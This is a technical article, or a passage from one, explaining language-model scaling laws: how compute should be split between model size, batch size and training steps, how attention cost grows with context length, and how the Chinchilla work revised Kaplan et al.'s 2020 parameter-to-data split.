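In 2020, researchers typically trained a model until it seemed close to convergence, which Kaplan and colleagues took to mean about 2% above its converged loss. They compared this with training a larger model to the same final loss but stopping 10% above that model's converged loss. The larger model has 2.7 times as many parameters but trains for 7.7 times fewer steps, so it uses 65% less compute. Stopping earlier saves compute because progress is slow near the end of training. For a given model, moving from 10% to 2% above the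 converged loss takes about eight times as many steps and lowers the loss by only 7%.

### How each part grows with compute

At the best split, the first term is always 1/1.1 of the loss and the second is always 0.1/1.1. Each quantity is then a power of the loss:

- N is proportional to L^(−1/0.076), or L^−13.16.
- B_crit is proportional to L^(−1/0.21), or L^−4.76, from the separate fit of critical batch size.
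- S_min is proportional to L^(−1/0.76), or L^−1.32.

Compute is proportional to the product of the three, so the exponents add up:

C_min is proportional to L^−(13.16 + 4.76 + 1.32) = L^−19.24.

To lower the loss by 1%, a developer needs a model about 14% larger, a batch 5% larger and 1.3% more training steps, which together take 21% more compute.

N therefore grows as C_min to the power 13.16/19.24, or 0.68. The exponents for batch size and steps are 4.76/19.24 and 1.32/19.24, or 0.25 and 0.07. The three exponents sum to one because they are shares of the growth in compute. Model size has the largest share because the loss falls so slowly as the model grows. To keep the two terms in balance, the model has to grow a lot for each small increase in steps.

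The loss is inversely proportional to C_min raised to the power 1/19.24, or 0.052. In the main text, Kaplan and colleagues report 0.054 for this exponent and 0.71 for the model-size exponent, but their published constants give 0.052 and 0.68. The C4 constants of Su and colleagues give nearly the same exponents for the split: 0.67 for model size, 0.25 for batch size and 0.08 for steps.

Kaplan et al. take their recommended exponents from the corrected runs. They measured the exponent for model size, 0.73, directly. They derived the one for batch size from two fits. B_crit grows as L^−4.8 and the loss falls as C_min^−0.05, so the batch size exponent is 4.8 × 0.05 = 0.24. The exponent for steps is the remaining 0.03, which they considered small enough to be consistent with zero.

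Because the exponent for steps is a remainder, any error in the other two carries over to it. If the true exponent for batch size were 0.20, the one for steps would be 0.07, and 1,000 times more compute would require 62% more steps instead of 23%. The split between batch size and steps therefore depends heavily on critical batch sizes measured on just two models.

The derivation also explains the exponent of 0.88 in the uncorrected runs. If a fixed batch is always far above the critical size, only increases in model size and steps are useful, and the exponent for model size is 13.16/(13.16 + 1.32) = 0.91. If the fixed batch is always far below the critical size, the exponent is 0.68. As the budget grew, the 2020 runs moved from the first case towards the second, so their exponent falls between the two values.

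The derived and fitted results agree less well on the amounts than on the exponents. At 1 PF-day of minimum compute, the fit to the corrected runs gives a model with 1.3 billion parameters and at least 5,400 steps, while the derivation with the published constants gives about 600 million parameters and 13,000 steps. The difference may come partly from the early part of the loss curve, where the equation fits worst. A factor of two in model size is also hard to detect, because it changes the final loss very little.

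### What 1,000 times more compute would buy

The table starts from the fitted values at 1 PF-day and applies the fitted exponents.

| Quantity | Derived exponent | Fitted exponent | At 1 PF-day | At 1,000 PF-days | Growth (fitted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.68 | 0.73 | 1.3 billion parameters | 200 billion | 155 times |
| Critical batch size | 0.25 | 0.24 | 2 million tokens | 10.5 million | 5.2 times |
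| Minimum steps | 0.07 | 0.03 | 5,400 | 6,600 | 1.2 times |

The loss falls from about 2.66 to 1.88. The model grows by a factor of 155, while the number of tokens processed grows by a factor of only 6.5. With the derived exponents, the model would grow by a factor of 113, the batch by 5.5 and the number of steps by 1.6. Most of the new compute goes into model size in both cases, but the derived exponents give a model about a quarter smaller.

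The budgets and steps in the table are minimums. At a batch of 2 million tokens, the smaller model would take 10,800 steps and 2 PF-days. A developer with exactly 1 PF-day would have to train a smaller model, use a smaller batch for more steps, or combine the two.

### The price of an oversized batch

At a fixed budget C, training with a batch k times the critical size leaves C/(1 + k) of useful compute. The rest goes to averaging gradients that are already accurate enough. Under the fitted exponents, the optimal model size falls by a factor of (1 + k)^0.73, and the loss rises by a factor of (1 + k)^0.05.

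The table shows this calculation for a budget of 1 PF-day. Its values are approximations from Kaplan et al.'s equations, not measurements from training runs. Each batch size is compared with the critical size at the loss the run reaches. The critical size is smaller for weaker models, so ten times the critical size is 11 million tokens here rather than 20 million.

| Batch relative to critical size (k) | Useful compute | Batch size (tokens) | Model size (parameters) | Steps | Loss |
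|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 0.2 million | 1.21 billion | 59,000 | 2.67 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.7 million | 0.78 billion | 10,600 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 25% | 4.3 million | 0.47 billion | 6,900 | 2.85 |
| 10 | 9% | 11 million | 0.23 billion | 5,500 | 3.00 |

Compared with using a very small batch, training at the critical batch size reduces the model size the budget allows to 0.60 times as large and raises the loss by 3.5%. At ten times the critical batch size, the model is 0.17 times as large and the loss is 13% higher. Because loss falls slowly with compute, a 3.5% increase cancels the benefit of doubling the budget, and a 13% increase cancels the benefit of multiplying it by eleven.

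Even so, training at the critical batch size can be sensible. Increasing the batch size from 0.1 to 1 times the critical size cuts the number of training steps by 82% and raises the loss by 3%. Increasing it from 3 to 10 times the critical size saves only another 20% of the steps, halves the model size and raises the loss by 5%.

Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, a study from the chip company Cerebras, use the same formula for the extra compute a large batch requires. They also trained a 610-million-parameter model at different batch sizes, always on 20 tokens per parameter, so every run used about the same compute. For each batch size, they tuned the weight decay, a setting that pulls the parameters towards zero during training.

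| Batch (sequences) | Relative to the best batch | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 63 | 0.25 | 2.579 |
| 252 | 1 | 2.563 |
| 1,008 | 4 | 2.592 |
| 4,032 | 16 | 2.733 |
| 8,064 | 32 | 2.891 |

A batch four times the best size raised the loss by only 1%, but one 32 times the best size raised it by 13%. Model size was fixed in this comparison, so the larger batches simply left the model with fewer training steps, whereas the calculation above lets the developer choose a smaller model to compensate. In both cases, the harm from an oversized batch is small at first and grows quickly.

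The smallest batch also did slightly worse than the best one, which the formula rules out, so in practice a batch can be too small as well as too large. Schaipp estimated the range of batch sizes that waste at most 5% of compute and found that the largest is about four times the smallest. A developer can therefore miss the best batch size by about a factor of two in either direction without wasting much compute.

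### The cost of choosing the wrong model size

Model size leaves room for error too. Kaplan and colleagues derived how much more compute a model needs to reach a given loss if it is r times the best size for that loss:

compute relative to the minimum = r × [1 + 10 × (1 − r^−0.076)]^(−1/0.76).

The factor after r is the number of training steps relative to the best model's. The loss is the same in every case, so the critical batch size is too, and compute depends only on model size and the number of steps.

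| Model size relative to the best (r) | Steps relative to the best model | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 39% |
| 0.6 | 1.9 | 16% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2.2 | 0.55 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 61% |

Models between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size thus need at most 20% more compute. On the corrected trend, 20% more compute lowers the loss by about 0.9%, or 0.02 nats per token at a loss of 2.66. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the loss varies by about as much between runs that differ only in their random starting point. Experiments can therefore show that a model is ten times too large, but can hardly distinguish the best size from twice that size.

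The compute needed to reach the target loss rises slowly as the model grows beyond the best size, and much faster as it shrinks below it. A model smaller than about 0.29 times the best size can never reach the target, because its converged loss is too high. Kaplan et al. warn against trusting the formula for very large models, because such models would reach the target early in training, where the equation for the loss does not hold.

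A developer may have good reasons to train a model smaller or larger than the best size. A smaller model needs less compute each time someone uses it, and this saving can outweigh the extra training compute. A larger model needs fewer training steps (45% fewer at 2.2 times the best size), so it finishes training sooner if enough chips can share the work of each step.

### Why larger models and larger batches go together

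A developer can reach a given loss in fewer steps by using a larger model or a larger batch. If the developer starts with the compute-optimal model size and the critical batch size, 20% more compute would allow either a 40% larger batch, which would cut the steps by 14%, or a model 2.2 times as large, which would cut them by 45%. These step counts overstate the larger model's advantage, because each of its steps takes 2.2 times as much arithmetic, and dividing one model across more chips is harder than giving each chip its own part of the batch.

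Model size and batch size increase together as the compute budget grows, because larger models reach lower losses, where the critical batch size is larger.

Under Kaplan et al.'s equations, if training stops 10% above the converged loss, the critical batch size grows from about 0.4 million tokens for a model with 10 million parameters to 2.3 million for one with 1 billion and 12 million for one with 100 billion. The last figure is extrapolated well beyond the models they tested. The smallest of these models would use about 30 times its minimum compute with a batch of 12 million tokens, and the largest would take about 30 times its minimum number of steps with a batch of 0.4 million.

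## What longer training sequences cost and what they gain

A developer can also enlarge a batch by making each sequence longer, which gives the model more preceding text to predict from. Longer sequences take more compute per token and, if the number of sequences stays the same, push the batch towards or past its critical size. They lower the loss on tokens late in the sequence, but this benefit shrinks as sequences grow.

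### Attention's share of compute

The compute that 6NBS leaves out comes from attention, the operation through which each token draws information from earlier tokens in its sequence. This compute depends on the number of earlier tokens.

In each layer, the network represents a token by lists of numbers whose length is the model's width, d_model. To process a token, it multiplies two such lists to get a score for each earlier token, which takes 2 × d_model operations per score. It then adds up information from the earlier tokens, weighted by the scores, which takes another 2 × d_model operations per earlier token. A token in a sequence of n_ctx tokens has on average n_ctx/2 tokens before it, so these attention steps take about 2 × n_ctx × d_model operations per token in each layer. This matches the count in Kaplan and colleagues. A program that computes every score and then discards those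 for later tokens uses twice as many operations.

A standard layer has about 12 × d_model² parameters, so multiplying by them takes 24 × d_model² operations per token. Compared with that, attention adds

n_ctx / (12 × d_model).

The number of layers cancels out. The ratio is the same in the backward pass, so it holds for training as a whole.

Kaplan and colleagues left this term out because it was small in most of their models. For the largest, with a width of 1,600 and a context of 1,024 tokens, attention adds 5% to the compute that the formula gives. It adds 67% for a network of width 128, and nearly 11 times the formula's figure for the smallest, of width 8. They warn that their compute trends may be unreliable once the context length reaches about 12 times the width.

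GPT-3 has a width of 12,288, so its attention compute would equal its parameter compute at a context of 147,456 tokens. It used a context of 2,048. The table gives the extra compute from attention for both widths, and the resulting rise in loss for the wider model if the budget stays fixed.

| Context length | Extra compute, width 1,600 | Extra compute, width 12,288 | Rise in loss at fixed compute, width 12,288 |
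|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 11% | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| 8,192 | 43% | 5.6% | 0.3% |
| 32,768 | 171% | 22% | 1.0% |
| 131,072 | 683% | 89% | 3.2% |
| 1,048,576 | 55 times | 7.1 times | 11% |

The last column uses Kaplan et al.'s corrected compute trend, which has an exponent of 0.050. At 131,072 tokens, each token takes 1.89 times as much compute, so only 53% of the budget goes to multiplying by parameters. This raises the loss by a factor of 1.89^0.05, or 1.032, which is an increase of 0.06 nats at a loss of 2 nats per token. The longer context has to lower the loss by more than this to justify the extra compute.

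The true penalty is slightly larger, because a developer with less useful compute would train a smaller model, and attention takes a larger share of the compute in a narrower model. If depth and width shrink together, the extra compute at 131,072 tokens is about 106% and the loss rises by 3.7%.

These figures are for full attention, in which every token can attend to all earlier tokens in its sequence. Designs that restrict some layers to recent tokens take less compute.

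### Two ways to lengthen the sequences

Suppose a developer using batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens wants to train on sequences of 8,192 tokens. Keeping 512 sequences per batch makes the batch eight times as large, about 4.2 million tokens. Whether that is wasteful depends on the critical batch size, which depends on the loss at which training stops. The table applies Kaplan et al.'s formula to both batches, ignoring attention.

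| Target loss (nats per token) | Critical batch size | Reduction in steps | Increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.29 million tokens | 1.4 times | 5.5 times |
| 3 | 1.1 million tokens | 2.5 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 7.7 million tokens | 5.5 times | 1.4 times |

At a loss of 3, the original batch is about half the critical size and the new one is nearly four times it. The run takes 2.5 times fewer steps, but each step processes eight times as many tokens, so parameter compute rises by a factor of 3.2. Including attention, compute rises by a factor of 4.4 for a model of width 1,600 and 3.4 for one of width 12,288. At a loss of 2, both batches are below the critical size, and most of the additional tokens are useful.

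The other way is to keep 524,288 tokens per batch and cut the number of sequences from 512 to 64. By the formula, the run then needs as many steps and tokens as before, so compute rises only because of attention, by 36% at width 1,600 and 5% at width 12,288. This is usually the better choice for a developer who wants a longer context and already has a suitable batch size. It is also a cleaner experiment, because the first method changes the context length and the batch size together.

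### Whether tokens in one sequence count separately

Both calculations assume that 8,192 tokens from one sequence improve the gradient estimate as much as 8,192 tokens from eight sequences. This may not hold, because tokens in the same document share a subject, style and vocabulary, and so tend to push the parameters in similar directions.

The effect can be large even if the similarity is slight. Let σ² be the variance of a single token's gradient, and let the gradients of two tokens in the same sequence have correlation ρ, with no correlation between sequences. For m sequences of n tokens each, the variance of the batch gradient is

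(σ² / mn) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The first factor is the variance if the tokens were independent, and the bracket is the factor by which similarity between tokens increases it. Pollsters face the same problem when they interview several members of one household.

If the correlation were 0.001, a value chosen only as an example, the bracketed term would be 2.0 for sequences of 1,024 tokens and 9.2 for sequences of 8,192. Lengthening all 512 sequences from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens would then lower the variance by 43%, compared with 88% if the tokens were independent. Keeping the batch at 524,288 tokens by using only 64 of the longer sequences would multiply the variance by 4.5.

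Real sequences are less uniform than this. The similarity between tokens probably weakens with distance, and a long sequence may contain several documents. Documents in WebText2 average about 1,100 tokens, so a sequence of 8,192 tokens made by joining documents end to end would hold about seven. Tokens from unrelated documents are close to independent, but the earlier documents help little in predicting the later ones. A single long document provides more useful context, but its tokens are less independent.

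The best direct evidence for counting tokens is still McCandlish et al.'s 2018 result for LSTMs. The evidence for Transformers is harder to interpret. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained 151-million-parameter models on contexts of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. For each length, they compared how many steps different batch sizes needed to reach a target loss. The relative number of steps varied with batch size in much the same way at all four lengths, and they used this to justify training on 512 tokens in the rest of their experiments.

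The implication depends on whether batch size is measured in tokens or sequences. If the curves match when batches are counted in tokens, then tokens in a long sequence are worth as much as tokens in separate short ones. If they match when batches are counted in sequences, then the critical batch size in tokens is eight times larger at 4,096 tokens than at 512, and a sequence acts as roughly one example, regardless of its length. Zhang and colleagues mostly count batches in sequences, but they do not specify the unit when discussing this comparison.

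If the number of sequences were all that mattered, keeping 512 sequences in the worked example and making each one eight times longer would save no steps and would take eight times the compute, plus the extra compute for attention. The savings in the table above are therefore closer to a best case.

### How the loss falls along a sequence

Longer sequences can lower the loss because a token is easier to predict when more text comes before it. Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss at each position in the 1,024-token context and found that it fell as a power of the position. Each doubling of the preceding text therefore lowers the loss by about the same proportion.

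Most of the benefit therefore comes early. Going from position 1 to position 1,024 takes ten doublings, and the first five are complete by position 32. The next doubling, which brings the same proportional gain, requires another 1,024 tokens, and the one after that another 2,048. The team suggested that the pattern might come from the architecture and training method, or from language itself, in which the statistical links between words weaken as a power of the distance between them.

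LSTMs predicted early tokens as well as Transformers of the same size, trained on the same data and context length, but fell behind on later ones. An LSTM has to compress all earlier tokens into a fixed number of values, whereas attention gives a Transformer direct access to any of them.

The loss fell more steeply with position in larger models, so they gained more from the same amount of preceding text. They were also better at finding patterns in just a few tokens. Their loss was lower than that of smaller models at every position except the first, where there is almost no context to use.

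Kaplan and colleagues also trained models on contexts of only 8 tokens. Even modestly sized ones predicted the earliest tokens better than the largest models trained on 1,024-token contexts. This is probably because a model trained on short contexts can devote all its capacity to predicting from a few tokens, while one trained on long contexts also has to learn long-range patterns. The first eight positions make up less than 1% of a 1,024-token sequence, so training does little to maintain performance there. The researchers concluded that much larger models trained on long contexts should be able to improve further.

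Training time has a similar effect. A single model tracked through training learned short-range patterns before longer-range ones. A model whose training stops early, as is compute-optimal, may therefore get less from a long context than its size would suggest.

### A lower average without better predictions

Longer sequences can lower the average loss even if the model has not become better at predicting anything. The first tokens in every sequence are harder to predict because they have little text before them, and they make up a smaller fraction of a longer sequence.

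Suppose the loss at position T is 2 + 5/√T, a formula chosen only for illustration. The average loss is 2.31 over 1,024 positions and 2.22 over 2,048. The longer context has a 4% lower average loss, but the loss at each of the first 1,024 positions is the same. Under Kaplan et al.'s trend, a 4% improvement would take more than twice the compute, so comparing average losses across context lengths can be misleading.

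Longer sequences lowered the loss in an experiment by Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), reported in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*. They trained a model with 144 million parameters on sequences of 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, with batches of 1 million and 4 million tokens. Early in training, the loss abruptly started to fall more slowly. With the longer sequences, the loss at that point was 3.24 instead of 3.28 for the smaller batch, and 3.23 instead of 3.26 for the larger one. The loss also fell slightly faster afterwards.

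These losses came from the training batches, so each model was scored on sequences of the length it was trained on. The researchers then tested saved copies of the models on new text, all in sequences of 1,024 tokens. The advantage from longer training sequences disappeared, while the one from larger batches remained, although at the same step a run with the larger batch had processed four times as many tokens.

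Training on 2,048 tokens therefore did not improve predictions from shorter contexts. The longer training may still have been useful, because the test didn't measure loss beyond position 1,024, where the extra training would matter. A fairer comparison would score both models on texts as long as those the finished model will handle. This would remove the apparent gain if those texts are mostly short, and would include positions missing from the shorter training sequences if they are long.

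Mircea and colleagues observed that the gain on training batches appeared only after the slowdown. They suggest that models learn to use the extra text later in training, which agrees with the 2020 finding that models learn short-range patterns first. Their fitted values are less clear on the timing, because the loss at the slowdown already includes part of the gain.

### Long contexts need enough training text

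More context can also make the loss worse. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, explain this by dividing the loss at context length l into two parts:

L(l) = R(l) + A(l)/D^α(l).

R(l) is the loss of a perfect predictor that sees only l tokens. It falls as l grows, because a perfect predictor can only benefit from more text. The second part is the extra loss of the actual model, trained on a dataset of D tokens. It grows with l, because the model has to learn how the next token depends on more earlier tokens. In their theory, a longer context also lowers the exponent α, so the extra loss shrinks more slowly as the dataset grows.

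To estimate the first part, Shi and colleagues measured the loss of large, well-trained language models while limiting how much context they received. The results closely followed C_0 + C/l^γ, where l is the context length and C_0, C and γ are constants. This power law levels off at C_0, so each doubling of the context reduces the first part of the loss by less than the previous one. Beyond some length, the growing shortfall outweighs this improvement. More training data reduces the shortfall, so the best length increases.

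They tested this prediction by training a small version of GPT-2, with 6 layers and a width of 768, on datasets of 200 million to 750 million tokens of web text. For each dataset, they trained models at several context lengths until the loss on unseen text began to rise. The context length that gave the lowest loss increased with the size of the dataset. Beyond that length, even relevant additional text made predictions worse.

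The direction of this result is more useful than the exact lengths. The model had only about 42 million parameters outside its embeddings, and the datasets were tiny by current standards. The model was also trained until it overfit and its loss on unseen text rose, whereas large developers often have enough text to avoid much repetition. At their scale, the best context length is probably much longer, and compute is likely to limit them before data does. But long documents are scarcer than short ones, so a developer could have plenty of text overall and still have too little to teach a model long-range patterns.

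### Longer contexts and the best model size

Under a fixed budget, using more compute for attention means a smaller model, fewer training tokens or both. In a model of width 1,024, attention adds 17% to the compute per token at a context of 2,048 tokens and 133% at 16,384. The longer context therefore doubles the total compute per token, so the product of parameters and training tokens has to fall by about half.

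In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers on contexts of 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens, varying model size at several fixed compute budgets and including attention in the compute count. They kept the number of tokens per batch the same at each length, so batches of longer sequences had fewer sequences. As the context grew, the compute-optimal model became markedly smaller and was trained on markedly fewer tokens.

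With longer sequences, the best model size and the number of training tokens both fell in the experiments. This was not obvious in advance, because attention compute grows in proportion to a model's width while its parameters grow with the square of the width, so a wider model spends a smaller share of its compute on attention. That favors using the remaining compute to train a larger model on fewer tokens, but the effect was too weak to prevent the drop in model size.

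The same study also trained xLSTMs, recent variants of the LSTM. Their compute per token does not grow with context length. As the context grew, their best model size fell only slightly, and their best number of training tokens rose slightly. This contrast supports the view that most of the change in the Transformers came from the compute for attention rather than from some difficulty in learning from long sequences.

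Beck and colleagues do not compare losses at different context lengths. Their method of filling sequences avoids splitting documents, so longer sequences can hold longer documents, which changes the mix of text. Their results therefore show how to adapt a Transformer to a longer context, but not whether the longer context improves the model enough to justify the extra compute.

6NBS can underestimate the compute needed for a long-context run. A model size that is best at 2,048 tokens will be too large at 16,384 if the budget stays the same. For very wide models, the error is small until the context is much longer, because the share of compute that 6NBS omits depends on the ratio of context length to width.

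### What average loss leaves out

The average loss counts every token equally, and most tokens are about as easy to predict from the last few hundred tokens as from the last hundred thousand. The exceptions may be few but important. In a long contract, for example, the correct answer to a question may depend on a definition fifty pages earlier.

Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on distant text, and that a longer context raises the probability the model gives to that token from 1% to 90%. The loss on that token falls by 4.5 nats, but the average loss falls by only 0.0045. If the average loss is 2, this is an improvement of about 0.2%, far smaller than the 3.2% increase in loss that a context of 131,072 tokens causes for a model of GPT-3's width under a fixed compute budget. The longer context would therefore be a waste of compute if average loss were all that mattered, but a task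 that requires getting those tokens right would be feasible only with the longer context.

Results on specific tasks support this distinction. Shi and colleagues tested trained models on a question-answering benchmark in which each long input joins many paragraphs, only one of which contains the answer. They varied how often that paragraph was near the end and how much of the input the model could see, and measured accuracy. The amount of visible text that gave the best accuracy was larger when the answers were spread more evenly through the input than when they were mostly near the end.

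In both cases, accuracy rose at first and then fell, because the extra text also made it harder for the models to find the relevant paragraph. Most models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family showed a similar pattern in other tests with long inputs. A model's stated context length is therefore a poor guide to how much text it can use well, and longer training sequences are useful only if the model learns to pick out the relevant text.

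### Training on short sequences first

Developers usually save compute by training on short sequences for most of a run and lengthening them near the end. If a model of GPT-3's width trained on 131,072-token sequences throughout, attention would add 89% to its compute. If it used 4,096-token sequences for the first 95% of its tokens and the longer ones for the last 5%, attention would add only 7%. Under Kaplan et al.'s compute trend, the resulting increase in loss would fall from 3.2% to about 0.3%.

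Training on short sequences first also suits how models learn. They pick up short-range patterns first, so much of the extra attention compute for long sequences early in training would go to text the model cannot yet use. Short sequences also let each batch draw on more documents and let the developer save scarce long documents for when the model can benefit from them. These are good reasons for the practice, but none of the experiments above directly compares a short-then-long schedule with long sequences throughout.

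Changing the sequence length partway through training has its own drawback. Zhou and colleagues tested two ways of enlarging the batch while training a mixture-of-experts model. One added sequences, while the other kept the number of sequences the same and lengthened them from about 4,000 tokens to 5,000 after 250 billion training tokens, and to 6,000 after 375 billion. Both methods used the same batch sizes.

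When the sequences reached 6,000 tokens, the model's scores on exam questions in English and Chinese dropped immediately but later recovered. The researchers attribute the drop to the change in the structure of the training samples, and they regard adding sequences as the better way to enlarge a batch in ordinary pretraining. They also warn that longer sequences could shift what the model learns towards long texts.

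For a developer who wants a longer context, that shift is the purpose of the change. The exam questions were short, so the test could detect disruption but not any new ability to use distant text. A run that lengthens its sequences near the end needs to leave enough training afterwards for the model to recover. Zhou and colleagues list the instability from changing sequence length as an unsolved problem, and their single comparison does not establish how much training is enough.

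## How the split between parameters and data was corrected

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended that model size grow as the 0.73 power of compute. Later work lowered this exponent to about 0.5, so that parameters and training tokens grow at roughly the same rate. With 100 times more compute, a model would have 29 times more parameters and train on 3.5 times more tokens under the 2020 rule, compared with about ten times more of each under the corrected rule. The 2020 paper already contained a sign of the error, most of which came from measurements on very small models.

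### Two laws that cross

Under the 2020 split, if a developer trains at the critical batch size and never repeats text, the number of training tokens grows as C_min^0.26, so ten times more compute comes with only 1.8 times more text. Kaplan et al. also found that the lowest loss a large model can reach with D tokens falls as D^−0.095. With tokens growing as C_min^0.26, this limit falls as roughly C_min^−0.025, while the predicted loss of compute-optimal training falls as C_min^−0.050. Because the predicted loss falls about twice as fast as the limit, it eventually becomes lower than any model could reach with that much text.

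Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at about 10^4 PF-days, 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. They warned that these values could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, because small changes in the exponents move the crossing substantially. The crossing is also sensitive to the number of training tokens at 1 PF-day, which is 4 × 10^10 in one of the paper's equations and 2 × 10^10 in a table. The crossing is at about 8,000 PF-days with the smaller value and about 100,000 with the larger.

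The laws were also inconsistent about overfitting. Experiments on small datasets implied that the amount of text should grow as N^0.74, or C_min^0.54, to keep overfitting under control. Ten times more compute would then require 3.5 times more text, but the compute-optimal law gave only 1.8 times more. Large compute-optimal models should therefore start to overfit even if they see every token only once, which is odd because a model that trains only on new text is always being tested on text it has not seen.

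Kaplan et al.'s more obvious reading was that the laws stop working at or before the crossing. They also conjectured that the crossing might mark the point at which a model has extracted all the reliable information in text. In that case, 1.7 nats would be a rough estimate of the entropy of language, the uncertainty about the next token that no predictor could remove, and the loss would level off at or above that value.

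Even if the conjecture were right, the limit would apply only to sequences of 1,024 tokens, not to language as a whole. Both laws describe the average loss over sequences of that length, so they don't account for tokens that become predictable only with more text.

### What a model learns from one pass

Later in 2020, OpenAI researchers proposed an explanation that supports the first reading. A given body of text contains a limited amount that a model can learn. A small model learns only a little of it in a single pass, so making the model larger is an efficient way to learn more from the same text. This is why the 2020 laws favor size so strongly. A large enough model learns most of what the text offers in one pass. Its loss is then close to the limit set by the data, so enlarging it further helps little and more progress requires more text.

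By this account, data would become the main constraint at around GPT-3's size. Some observers went further and predicted that training on text alone would bring little progress beyond GPT-3. That model had already processed 300 billion tokens, and the filtered web crawl used to train it held only 410 billion.

They were right that developers would need to use more of their compute on data, but they underestimated how much text developers could collect. Meta trained Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to the figures in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Ardalani, Kang and colleagues, 2026). That is 52 times as many tokens as GPT-3 was trained on.

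### The Chinchilla experiments

DeepMind researchers corrected the split in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Most of the models in their analysis had more than 500 million parameters, whereas many of Kaplan et al.'s 2020 models had fewer than 100 million. The team estimated the best split between parameters and data in three ways.

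- They trained each model size with four different lengths of learning-rate schedule and recorded which run had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. The best model size grew as C^0.50.
- They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. At every budget, the loss was lowest at an intermediate size, and this size grew as C^0.49.
- They fitted an equation for the loss to all the final results. It gave an exponent of 0.46.

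The fitted equation is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss of a perfect predictor. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens. N includes the embeddings here, and D is the number of tokens processed.

With compute C = 6ND fixed, a model 1% larger trains on about 1% fewer tokens. This lowers the second term by α% and raises the third by β%. These changes cancel when α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β, so the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)). If α = β, parameters and tokens both grow as the square root of compute.

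The equation also removes the contradiction in the 2020 laws. With D tokens, the loss cannot fall below E + B/D^β, however large the model, so the predicted compute-optimal loss stays above the limit set by the data.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) lists the original constants and a re-estimate by researchers at Epoch AI from the same data. The re-estimate has α = 0.348, β = 0.366, A = 482, B = 2,085 and E = 1.82, and gives an exponent of 0.51 instead of 0.46. With this change, the third method agrees with the other two.

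Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 1 billion parameters should train on 20 billion tokens, and one with 67 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion. Developers turned these estimates into a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind had recently trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The new estimates implied that a model about a quarter of the size, trained on over four times as much text, would do better with the same compute. To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

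The last column of the table uses the re-estimated constants. It shows the compute each model used divided by the least compute that could reach the same predicted loss.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute relative to the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 3.0 |
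| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1.0 |

By the same equation, limited data adds 0.13 nats to Gopher's loss and limited model size adds 0.05. For Chinchilla, each adds about 0.08. Chinchilla's total loss is less than 0.03 nats lower, but a reduction of this size takes a lot of compute when the loss is already close to the minimum the equation allows.

Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of language tasks, it averaged 65.1%, compared with 54.4% for Gopher. Chinchilla also takes about a quarter as much compute to run as Gopher.

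The comparison was not perfectly controlled. Chinchilla was trained with a different version of the Adam optimizer, a slightly different tokenizer and a different mix of the same data sources. Its training text was four times as large and so more likely to include some of the test material, which is why Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on its gains in predicting text than on its gains in exam-style tasks. They also had only these two comparable runs at large scale. Still, they made the prediction before the test, and the difference was large and consistent.

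At high budgets, their estimates of the best model size also grew slightly more slowly than a power law predicts, so the authors suspected that they were still overestimating the best size for very large models.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues thought the learning-rate schedule explained much of the discrepancy with Kaplan et al.'s result. In the 2020 runs, the learning rate fell over about 130 billion tokens, whatever the budget. A model stopped after 10 billion tokens still had a high learning rate, and its loss was higher than it would have been with a schedule that matched the length of the run. Short runs matter most at small budgets, so this could make the best model size seem to grow faster with compute than it does.

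Porian and colleagues tested this explanation and several others. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two collections of web text. They started with settings close to Kaplan et al.'s and corrected one thing at a time. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it, except that the last row returns to a constant learning rate after warmup. The last column extrapolates each RefinedWeb fit to Chinchilla's compute budget.

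| Setup | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Best model size at Chinchilla's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 setup | 0.86 | 0.84 | about 3 trillion |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 | 787 billion |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 | 292 billion |
| Match learning-rate decay to the budget | 0.57 | 0.57 | 183 billion |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 | 77 billion |

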